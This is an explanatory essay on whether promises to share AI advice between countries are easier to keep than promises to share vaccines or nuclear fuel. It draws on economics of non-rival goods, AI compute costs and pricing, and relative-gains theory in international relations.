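# Would AI advice be easier to share between countries than vaccines or nuclear material?

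## Why might AI advice be easier to share than vaccines or uranium?

Governments and companies that hold a valuable technology often promise to share it with countries that lack it. They have often broken such promises about vaccines and nuclear energy. Since 2018 leading companies, and later governments, have made similar promises about artificial intelligence (AI).

One reason promises to share AI advice may be easier to keep than promises to share vaccines or uranium is that sharing advice doesn't leave a country with less of it. A dose of vaccine protects one person, so while doses are short, a government that sends a million of them abroad leaves people at home waiting. Enriched uranium, the fuel in most nuclear reactors, has the same limitation, because once one reactor has burned a kilogram, no other reactor can use it. But if a health ministry asks an AI system how to keep vaccines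 cold in villages without electricity and gets a good answer, it can send that answer to every other ministry in the world and still have it.

### Rival goods, excludable goods and the cost of one more

A good is rival if one person's use of it stops others from using it, as with a sandwich, and non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others, as with the recipe for the sandwich. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the classic definition of non-rival goods in 1954, writing that each person's consumption of such a good "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption ..." (quoted in Rothbard, *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*).

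A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A film in a half-empty cinema is non-rival, because one more viewer takes nothing from the rest, but it is still excludable, because the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit or user. For a newspaper, it is the paper and ink for one more copy, but not the reporters' wages, which are the same however many copies the paper sells.

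In *Endogenous Technological Change*, a paper on why economies grow, the economist Paul Romer (1990) distinguishes rivalry from excludability. Rivalry depends only on the good itself, while excludability depends on both technology and law. For example, the owner of a computer program can use encryption or copyright to keep others from using the code, even though copying it costs almost nothing. Goods can therefore have both properties, either one alone, or neither. The parking space, program code and basic research in the table below are Romer's examples.

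| | The holder can keep others out | The holder cannot easily keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A dose of vaccine; a kilogram of enriched uranium | A parking space at a shopping centre, where enforcement would cost more than the space is worth |
| **Non-rival** | The code of a computer program; a secret formula | Basic scientific research, once published |

Some non-rival goods are widely shared and others are not, even though anyone could copy them. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares two non-rival inventions that show how much the holder's decision matters. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mother and child in a difficult birth. They hid the instrument in bags and under surgical drapes for more than three generations, because the secret brought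 them business. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device, and within a decade forceps became part of standard practice. Volvo did the opposite with the three-point seat belt in 1959, patenting the design and letting every other carmaker use it for free. One family's trade secret is thin evidence about how states behave, but it shows that secrecy can keep an easily copied design out of reach for a century, even when the materials to make it are available.

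Firms also have a commercial reason to keep others from using their designs. Romer imagines a company that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. Doubling the rival inputs X (here, factories and workers) doubles output F without any change to the design A, and more generally F(A, λX) = λF(A, X). This implies that F(A, X) = X · ∂F/∂X, so if the company pays each rival input what its last unit adds to output, nothing is left to pay for the 10,000 hours. A company that sells at marginal cost therefore never recovers the cost of its design, and one that foresees this will not do the research unless it can keep competitors from using at least part of the result.

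Romer also contrasts a written design with a skill, such as the ability to add. The skill is rival because it belongs to a person who can be in only one place, and "training the second person to add is as costly as training the first". Expert advice has mostly had this limit, since a reactor engineer working in Jakarta cannot also be in Nairobi. An AI system can answer questions from both cities at the same time.

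### What an AI advisor is

An AI advisor is an AI system that people use to answer questions, whatever else it can do. Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, have a stricter notion, the oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define it in *Thinking inside the box* as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They studied oracles because a system with flawed goals might do less harm if it could only answer questions, though they found even that kind of system hard to control. Current AI systems are not oracles, since the model that answers a question may also write software and operate a computer for hours.

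Whoever controlled a very strong AI advisor would gain power even if the system only answered questions. Its owner could ask where an enemy's software is weak, which drug to develop next or what a trading partner will settle for, and could decide who else gets to ask. Sam Altman (2026), head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *Our principles* that power may end up either spread among people or with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence". Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) write in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that a leading AI state might extract concessions from countries that depend on its systems, as countries that control oil or financial infrastructure do now.

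### Who has promised to share AI, and what they would share

OpenAI made "broadly distributed benefits" the first principle of its 2018 charter. The charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to using its influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". Although it promised to share the benefits, it also expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew.

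OpenAI's more recent promises are larger. Altman wrote in April 2026 that the goal was to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", though he could also imagine periods when OpenAI would give up some of its users' freedom to make society more resilient. Two months later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) listed "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" as one of the company's three main goals. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, describes its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Neither company names a country, an amount or a date in these statements, so an outsider would struggle to tell when either had broken its word.

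Governments have also made promises. Dennis and colleagues mention China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes "shared benefits" among its fundamental principles, and a 2024 American partnership with $100 million for wider access and training in developing countries. UN officials mostly appeal to others, because they have no authority over the companies that build the strongest systems. In July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments and technology companies to ensure that AI benefits all countries, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He has also called for a global fund for AI, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note.

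People who speak of sharing AI may have quite different things in mind. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three:

- **Resources** for building AI, such as compute (the computing capacity needed to train or run models), data, skilled people and information about training methods.
- **Access** to finished systems, through an app, through an interface on which other developers build their own products, or through a model that anyone may download.
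- **Money**, such as a part of company profits or of tax revenue.

Chips, engineers and money are rival, meaning that one country's use of them leaves less for others. Data and training methods are non-rival, but their holders can keep them secret. Access to AI advice is nearly non-rival, although a computer has to produce each new answer.

Access is also the easiest form of sharing for a provider to take back. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans on such benefits and then loses them may end up more vulnerable than before. In the summary on UN ODET's page *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs of the first Dialogue expressed a related worry. They asked for "capacity, not access alone", meaning that countries should acquire the means to develop and govern AI themselves.

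*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and training, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Under this framework, a promise to share AI includes withholding some of it.

### The scarcity view and the advantage view

Those who expect promises of AI advice to hold can argue from supply. Their argument, the scarcity view, runs as follows:

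1. Past promises to share vaccines and nuclear technology failed because supply was short.
2. Answers from an AI advisor are not in short supply, because once the system exists a further answer costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from anyone.
3. Therefore promises to share those answers should hold.

AI advice may be easier to share because the main expense comes before anyone uses the model. Dennis and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train Gemini Ultra, an earlier Google model, cost $191 million, which Google had to spend however many people went on to use it. They also observe that software tends to spread more easily than physical technology. By January 2025, people in most countries could use OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. In a summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded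 open models hundreds of millions of times, and that developers' prices for using advanced models were falling rapidly. Companies want customers, so some sharing may happen without any promise to share. Altman treats the cost of AI as a main obstacle to wide prosperity and wants to build enough data centres to bring it down.

The conclusion follows only if shortage was the whole cause of the earlier failures to share, which is a stronger claim than the wording of the first premise suggests. If a government kept its vaccine doses partly because it had too few and partly for some other reason, a plentiful supply would remove only the first obstacle.

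People who hold the advantage view think that states and firms withhold what gives them an edge over others, whatever it costs to supply, and that shortage was therefore not the whole cause. They can accept that vaccines and nuclear fuel were scarce, and even that AI answers are nearly free. They argue that information may be worth more to its holder while a competitor lacks it, and that a state may refuse an exchange that would benefit it if a rival would gain more.

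Wiaterek and Snoeij argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that governments control the spread of AI tightly because it has military as well as civilian uses. They also point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products. The health example doesn't settle whether AI advice would be easier to share, because pandemic products are often scarce too.

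A list of the countries where companies offer their AI services can't show whether anyone is withholding AI to gain an advantage. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left out China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Belarus. Shortage is a poor explanation for these gaps, because opening a website to one more country costs little. But sanctions, local censorship or fear of misuse could each explain them, even if no one was seeking an advantage.

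Information that is easy to copy and useful against a competitor is the better test. If the scarcity view is right, holders should have shared formulas, blueprints and data fairly readily, even in years when they hoarded doses and fuel. Under the advantage view, they should have kept such information from rivals and sometimes given scarce goods to countries that posed no threat to them.

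## Can an AI's answers really be copied at no cost?

The scarcity view assumes that another answer from an AI advisor costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from anyone. This is true of an answer already written, because anyone who has it can forward it. But a computer has to produce a new answer for each new question.

### The answer, the answering and the weights

One country can use a written answer without leaving less of it for others, but the more specific the question, the less a copy helps other countries. An analysis of weak points in Kenya's power grid costs nothing to send to Peru, but Peru needs an analysis of its own grid.

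Answering a new question uses compute, which is limited. When all the suitable computers are busy, one user's question delays or displaces another's, so answering is then rival.

The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are non-rival like a written answer, but they are useless without compute. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone may download. Its trillion weights take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Epoch AI assumes that serving the model to many people at a usable speed takes racks of 72 specialised Nvidia chips. A government could copy the file for almost nothing, but it would still need that hardware to offer the model widely.

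How much one user takes from another depends on how full the rack is. Models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. For every token it writes, the rack has to move all 500 gigabytes from memory to its processors, but one such pass can serve many users. Epoch AI estimates that a rack handling B questions at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, finishes them all in about

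T(B) = max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B) milliseconds.

With 100 users this comes to 919 milliseconds, and a 101st user adds half a millisecond, which nobody would notice. Above roughly 870 users the processors are fully occupied, so going from 1,000 users to 2,000 doubles everyone's wait from 1.5 seconds to 3. Like a cinema, the rack is non-rival only until it is full. Longer questions fill it sooner. With 25,000 tokens of input, the limit falls to about 130 users. Real racks also perform worse than the formula predicts. When Epoch AI adjusted its estimates to fit measured runs, its figure for output per rack fell by more than a third.

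### What 190 governments would pay

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a report of 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, based on 128,000 tokens of background would cost $1.82. Sending it to 190 governments would add almost nothing, so each government's share would be about a cent.

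If each of the 190 governments asks 1,000 questions of its own, the total cost is $19,760. This assumes that each question uses 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, which costs about 10 cents. Longer background documents raise the price because they add input tokens to every question.

Agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, cost much more. At each step, an agent re-reads what it has already read. Anthropic cut the price of this re-reading by 75% in September, to $0.20 per million tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). An agent that takes 1,000 steps, re-reading 128,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each, still costs $65.60, not counting anything new it reads. Anthropic also advertises that Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. If 1,000 agents each did a 1,000-step run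 like this one, a single project would cost $65,600.

| What the governments receive | Total at list price |
|---|---|
| One report, written once and copied to all 190 | $1.82 |
| 1,000 questions each, with 8,000 tokens of input per question | $19,760 |
| 1,000 questions each, with 25,000 tokens of input per question | $45,600 |
| 1,000 questions each, with 128,000 tokens of input per question | $202,160 |
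| 1,000 agent runs each | $12.5 million |
| 1,000 projects each, with 1,000 agents per project | $12.5 billion |

The scarcity view is close to right for ordinary questions, but not for large projects. A thousand short questions cost each government $104. They would also take little compute. On a model the size of Kimi K2.6, the 3.4 million Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's estimate could answer all 190,000 questions in about a hundredth of a second. The large projects cost $12.5 billion, more than the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

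List prices overstate what an answer costs the provider, because they also help pay for research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Revenue in the same six months was roughly $16 billion, based on the quarterly figures in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The compute for answering customers therefore cost Anthropic under $3 billion, on average less than a fifth of what they paid. Even at a fifth of the list price, the projects in the last row would cost $2.5 billion.

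### The White House objection to sharing Mythos

In April 2026 the White House cited limited computing power as a reason not to give more organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public and given it to about 50 organisations to test on their own systems, and it wanted to add about 70 more. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without impairing the government's own use. The National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, was already using the model.

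The compute objection is the less certain of the two. It comes from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* gives security as the reason and adds only that officials were "reportedly" worried about compute as well. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds, from the same Journal report, that David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors.

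Anthropic disagreed. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in more organisations.

Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic had reason to reassure customers and investors, and officials who wanted Mythos for government agencies had reason to call it scarce. Anthropic does seem to have been short of compute in general, since Epoch AI noted in May that the company had reduced customers' quotas at peak hours. But it could still have served 70 more organisations by giving its other customers less. The officials reportedly worried about who would come first, and a government that wants priority may object to new users whether or not compute is short. So the episode fits the advantage view about as well as the scarcity view.

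### Is access to the best models zero-sum?

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht made a broader version of the compute argument in *Cut Off* (May 2026). Leicht thinks providing access to a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is "a zero-sum game", in which one user's gain is another's loss.

Leicht compares AI with ordinary software. Microsoft can supply another copy of a program at very little cost, so it wants every customer it can get, and even a small country has some bargaining power as a buyer. An AI company has to find compute for each new customer, and sometimes it doesn't have enough for its existing ones. Leicht mentions that Anthropic was looking for spare capacity in other firms' data centres, including those of its rival xAI. Serving a new country also adds legal and product costs. The company may still want the country as a customer, but not enough for the country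 to insist on good terms.

Leicht expects the competition for access to go badly for most countries. The American government might require companies to offer their AI to American firms first, as some American lawmakers had proposed for chips. Or the companies might sell to whoever pays most, and Leicht doubts that European businesses or most governments would outbid the others.

The market is "zero-sum" while every chip is busy, but over a few years customers' payments help to build more data centres, so one country's demand can leave more for others to use later. Leicht seems to accept this, because he proposes that countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models.

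A provider also decides how much of its compute to use for answering questions. Anthropic used most of its compute in the first half of 2026 for research and development. It could have answered many more questions by doing less research, but would have risked falling behind OpenAI and Google. Part of the shortage customers face therefore comes from the company's wish to stay ahead, which is the motive the advantage view predicts.

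### Today's ability gets cheap, but the best model may not

The usual reply to worries like Leicht's is that AI gets cheaper very quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly, using standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. They took the number of tokens each model used on a test, multiplied it by the price of those tokens at the time, and so found what each score cost between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted the equation

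log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · score + β₂ · time,

where the score is on a transformed scale and β₂ shows how the price of a fixed score changes over time. Among the models that offered the best value, that price fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The researchers attribute about a factor of three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper chips and stronger competition. The estimate for programming is the shakiest, as it rests on only 21 data points.

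If prices keep falling at this rate, the 190,000 short questions that now cost $19,760 will cost between $2,000 and $4,000 in a year, for answers of the same quality. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar rate, though only "very roughly". At the fast end of this range, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. The real fall may be slower than the tests suggest, because some cheaper models are made by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Distilled models tend to do better on tests than on unfamiliar work.

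Leicht accepts that prices fall, but replies that this only makes today's best model cheap next year, when there will be a better one. Gundlach and colleagues also found evidence for this. While the price of achieving a given score fell, the price of running the best models on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Leicht also claimed that a "Mythos 2" would not be cheaper than Mythos. But in June Anthropic released Mythos 5, an upgrade to the original Mythos, at less than half the price per token. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Mythos 5 did. It is harder to say whether a finished piece of work also got cheaper, since a model that can work for days may use far more tokens than one that stops after an hour. Token prices also mostly fell during the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, even as the best models became more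 expensive to run.

How much this matters to a country depends on what it needs the model for. Last year's model can probably explain how to store vaccines as well as this year's can, and it costs much less. A central bank defending its payment system against attackers who have the newest model may need that model too. Leicht's argument is about cases like the central bank's, where being slightly behind a competitor or an attacker is harmful.

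### Compute was still short in 2026

Cheaper answers haven't ended the compute shortage, because people ask for more of them. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year, which still wouldn't buy enough compute to meet demand. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand estimate is rough because it relies on totals from Google and others that don't separate large models from small ones. In November, Epoch AI reported that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

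Anthropic's accounts show what the shortage costs a provider. On 2 November, the company added third-quarter results to the prospectus for its planned public share sale. Compute took 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. This includes compute for research as well as for answering. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, Amended* that the company had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts. Anthropic said such compute "currently costs significantly more" than the compute it buys for years ahead. It named this short-term compute as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss, along with $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. So when a provider's regular capacity is full, one more answer costs it more than the average answer.

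Anthropic has responded by committing to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, Nolan reported. About $214 billion of this depends on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or comes with a right to cancel, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's compute and also sell their own AI. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) noted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

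Anthropic seems to have responded more with usage limits than with higher prices. Lower prices on new models and discounts in contracts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The analyst Nick Patience cited a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. A country could therefore have to wait to use a model even if it had permission and enough money.

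### Which advice is non-rival, and which is rationed

A published answer to a question that many countries share, such as how to treat a crop disease or test drinking water, comes closest to the kind of advice the scarcity view describes. Producing it takes a few dollars' worth of compute, and a provider that promised to publish a library of such answers could not blame a shortage if it failed to deliver.

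Answering a country's own short questions uses compute that others could have used, but so little that compute is rarely a good reason to refuse, especially if an older model will do. Countries can also use open-weight models, which anyone may download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that the best of these were about four months behind the best closed models. A country that runs one still needs chips, but it doesn't have to share a provider's chips with that provider's other customers.

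Providers ration long tasks done by agents on the newest models through prices, usage limits or their choice of customers. These tasks include some of the help that governments may want most, such as searching a country's own software for weaknesses before an attacker does. A provider that had promised this help to every country could fail to deliver it for lack of compute, much as a vaccine maker could fail for lack of doses.

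## When does giving information away cost the giver?

The Chamberlens hid their forceps while Volvo gave away its seat belt. Both designs cost nothing to copy, so the cost of copying can't explain the difference. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. In 1813, a visitor to the Chamberlens' old house in Essex found three pairs of the forceps under the floorboards.

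The Chamberlens probably had more to lose from sharing their forceps design than Volvo did from sharing its seat belt design. Parents would have had little reason to pay a Chamberlen if any surgeon could use forceps. Drivers choose a car for many reasons besides its seat belts, and Volvo could expect some goodwill in return for sharing.

Even when information costs nothing to copy, sharing it can harm the holder in two ways. The holder is no longer the only one who knows it, and the recipient may become a stronger rival.

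### The value of being the only one who knows

A good's positional value is the part of its value that depends on others not having it. The term goes back to the economist Fred Hirsch, who wrote about "positional goods" in 1976. Almost all of a trading tip's value is positional, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed with an example about corn in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971).

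In a weather version of the example, every farmer will have 200 units of corn next year if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. Farmers can trade promises to deliver one unit of corn next year. A promise that applies only in good weather trades for 0.3 units of today's corn, and one that applies only in bad weather trades for 0.5. Each farmer can also plant one unit of today's corn for either good or bad weather, and gets 2.5 extra units if that weather comes. Bad-weather corn is worth more, so everyone plants for bad weather.

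Suppose the weather will be good. If nobody knows this, each farmer ends up with 200 units. If everybody knows, they all plant for good weather and get 202.5. But if only one farmer knows, she can sell promises of all 82.5 units of her bad-weather corn, which she knows she will never have to deliver. She gets 41.25 units of today's corn for them, buys promises of 137.5 units of good-weather corn, and ends up with 337.5.

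So the forecast is worth 137.5 units to her if she alone has it, and 2.5 if everyone does. The other 135 units come from the people she trades with. Telling them the forecast beforehand would take no effort, but she would lose those 135 units.

She does gain by telling them afterwards if she first puts everything she owns into good-weather promises. Announcing the forecast then raises their price from 0.3 to 0.5 and makes her about two-thirds richer. Hirshleifer thought inventors could profit in a similar way. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from its seeds, in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to stop others from copying it. He could instead have bet on how the gin would change the prices of cotton and the land it grew on, and then gained from every copy. Such bets are risky because many other things also move prices, but a holder of information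 can sometimes earn more by spreading it than by hiding it.

Some information also keeps its positional value longer. Hirshleifer distinguishes foreknowledge, such as a weather forecast, from discovery, such as learning the properties of a new alloy. Everyone eventually finds out about the weather, so a farmer's advantage from a forecast is gone by harvest. But the way to build forceps stays unknown to others until someone shares it or works it out, so the Chamberlens kept their advantage until Palfijn independently came up with a similar instrument.

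### When the recipient is a rival

The farmer wants to be the only one with the forecast, but she has no reason to fear a neighbour's good harvest. A government may fear a richer neighbour, because no higher authority protects states from one another. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states therefore care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain from an exchange compared with a rival. A state may turn down a deal that would make it richer if its rival would gain more.

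Grieco put this into a formula, which Lieshout (1992) restates and criticises in *Neo-institutional realism*. If a state gains V from a deal and its partner gains W, the deal is worth

U = V − s(W − V)

to the state, where s measures how much it minds the gap. In Lieshout's example, the state gains 25, the partner gains 60, and s is 0.7. The deal is then worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state just about accepts. If s were 0.8, the deal would be worth −3 and the state would refuse.

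Lieshout objects that Grieco did not consider what happens if a state refuses to cooperate. A country that expects an invasion may welcome an alliance that benefits its ally far more than itself, because the alternative is destruction. The objection also applies to information, because withholding an answer that a rival can get from someone else next week holds the rival back for only a week.

Two states can both have the whole of a piece of information, such as a formula, but they have to divide land or money. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) points out that when two states divide a fixed good, whatever one gets the other does not, so any gain is relative. With information, whether one state's copy harms the other depends on what the first state can do with it.

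Some governments may worry that sharing even safety information would help a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a country leading in AI may refuse to do joint safety research because its rival could use the results to catch up. Some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful.

### A rule for sharing

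Both kinds of loss fit into a simple rule. The holder shares when

g > c + kb,

where g is what the holder gets in return, c is the cost of supply, b is the recipient's benefit, and k is the share of b that counts as the holder's loss. The return g can be money, goodwill, other information or greater safety. The cost c includes any use of the good that the holder has to give up. The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented, with g set at 5 each time.

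| What the holder could share | c | b | k | c + kb | Does it share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce dose of vaccine | 20 | any | 0 | 20 | No |
| An answer about a crop disease | 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | Yes |
| A software flaw that nobody has fixed yet | 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | No |

A country may keep a vaccine dose because someone at home needs it, even though it wouldn't mind a foreign patient getting well. It may share AI advice about crops because it loses almost nothing from a better harvest abroad, perhaps a few grain exports. But it may keep a software flaw secret because another country could use the flaw to break into its computers, or could fix the flaw and so shut out its spies.

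Non-rivalry lowers only c. This explains why someone who holds the scarcity view expects the crop answer to be shared freely, and why a larger supply of vaccine would help. If new factories lowered c from 20 to 4, the holder would share the dose too. But c is already zero for the software flaw and can't be lowered further to make sharing more likely. Someone who holds the advantage view is right to expect secrecy about the flaw, but would be wrong to expect it about crops.

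The rule is close to Grieco's formula. If the holder's gain V is g − c and the recipient's gain W is b, then U is above zero exactly when

g − c > (s / (1 + s)) · b,

so k = s / (1 + s). Lieshout's state, with an s of 0.7, has a k of about 0.41. In Grieco's formula k never quite reaches 1, however much the state minds the gap. In practice k can be higher than 1, since a thief who gets into a hospital's computers may do far more damage than the stolen data is worth to the thief.

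A payment could leave both sides better off only if k is below 1. The recipient of the software flaw gains 100 and the holder loses 50, so both would be better off if the recipient paid 75. If k were 2, the holder would lose 200, which is more than the recipient would gain, so no payment could benefit both. Even when k is below 1, a sale may fail. Hirshleifer notes that a seller of secret information finds it hard to prove its worth, because "anyone could claim to have such knowledge". A poor country may also gain a great deal from an answer but lack the money to pay for it.

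Under this rule, more useful AI advice can be harder to share, unless what the holder gets in return grows with the recipient's benefit. Suppose better AI makes the crop answer worth 1,000 to the recipient instead of 100. The holder's loss then rises from 1 to 10, which is more than the 5 it gets in return. A company that charges more for a better answer gets a larger return, but a government that shares for goodwill may not.

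### How much do states care about a rival's gain?

Grieco's critics accept that states sometimes care about relative gains but think he exaggerated how often this stops them from cooperating. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that this concern hinders cooperation between two states but matters much less when more than two are competing.

Whether an exchange leaves a state behind its competitors depends partly on how many it has. Suppose a state gains 5 from an exchange and its partner gains 10. If there are no other states, the first state falls 5 behind. If there are nine others that gain nothing, its ten competitors gain an average of 1 each, so it comes out 4 ahead of the average. Refusing the exchange would keep it from falling behind its partner, but it would also give up its lead over the other nine.

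Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the argument. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Snidal answered with another proof that his result holds without the assumptions Grieco objected to.

Snidal's result is only partly reassuring about AI, because he accepts that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states matter most. Bucknall and colleagues describe the United States and China as the two leading AI powers, and each has reason to keep its best systems from the other. But each also has reason to offer AI to third countries, because a country that one of them refuses can turn to the other. The power that refuses then loses influence and does little to hold that country back.

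In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) raised a different doubt. Earlier theorists had mostly argued about whether states want to do well or to do better than their rivals. In Powell's model, the same state cares more or less about relative gains depending on the constraints it faces, such as how much it would lose by going to war. According to an essay on the international relations website E-IR, cooperation has poor prospects when states would lose little by fighting and becomes feasible when they would lose too much for fighting to be worthwhile.

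If Powell is right, k is not a fixed trait of a country. France had good reason to fear a German advance in aircraft design in 1938, but today French and German engineers build Airbus planes together. The two countries still compete for jobs and exports, but neither expects the other to attack. A promise to share AI may similarly fail when relations worsen, even if the price of an answer never changes.

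### Rival firms that trade what they know

Many companies don't guard everything they know, even though they lose money when competitors catch up. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied know-how at American steel minimills, plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces. Know-how is the knowledge needed to make or do something, as distinct from the material or the product. He and his colleagues interviewed managers at the four largest firms, at six others chosen at random, and at Quanex, which others in the industry had named as unusual.

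Ten of the eleven firms traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would phone someone he knew at another firm. The other engineer would help, expecting a similar favour later, unless the answer seemed vital to his own company. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free, or sent staff to help set up its equipment. The eleventh firm, Quanex, told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the others, and that secrecy was normal among makers of specialty steel, whom it saw as its real competitors. Von Hippel relied on the firms' own descriptions and could not check them, though the ten gave detailed and very similar accounts.

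Von Hippel explains the pattern with a small model. Let R be what a piece of know-how earns a firm when its trading partner has it too, and ΔR the extra it earns if the partner does not. Two firms each start with a different piece. If neither shares, each earns R + ΔR. If they trade, each has both pieces but loses the extra earnings from exclusivity, so each earns 2R. Trading is better for both when R > ΔR.

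With R = 10 and ΔR = 3, for example, each firm earns 20 if both share their know-how and 13 if neither does. A firm that takes its partner's know-how and gives nothing back earns 23 and leaves the partner with 10, so each is tempted to cheat. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both gain by cooperating but each gains more by cheating the other. Engineers who expect to need each other again have a reason not to cheat. With ΔR = 15, each firm earns 25 if both keep their know-how secret and only 20 if they trade, so they have no reason to start trading.

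This is the sharing rule with c = 0. The firm gets R in return and loses ΔR, the positional value of its know-how. Since the partner's benefit is also R, k is ΔR / R, and the firm gains from a swap whenever k is below 1. Rivals can therefore trade information that they would never give away, as long as each has something equally good to offer.

Von Hippel's other examples suggest that firms do pay attention to ΔR. Aerospace engineers told him and his students that they shared most know-how freely, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again once someone had won it. The know-how hadn't changed, but a competitor had no time to work it out alone before the contest. One minimill kept its method of rolling an unusual steel shape secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton, about half a minimill's cost of making a ton of ordinary wire rod. It lost the secret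 when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a meeting, which made the sales department furious.

As the last story shows, information can spread without its owner's consent. Engineers may help a friend at another firm partly because they might want a job there. Some minimills tried to trade know-how only with non-competitors, but knew that those firms might pass it on. A state faces the same problem with its allies. Suppose it would lose nothing if an ally learned of the software flaw, but there is a one in ten chance that the ally lets it slip to the rival. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 50 = 5, which cancels the return of 5.

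The minimills are good evidence that competitors sometimes share know-how, but weaker evidence that a country with strong AI will share it with countries that have none. Chaparral, one of the largest firms, explained that if others didn't let it into their plants, it wouldn't let them into its own. Bayou Steel said that how much it told another firm depended on how much that firm knew. A country with no AI industry has little know-how to trade, so it would have to offer something else, such as money, energy or political support.

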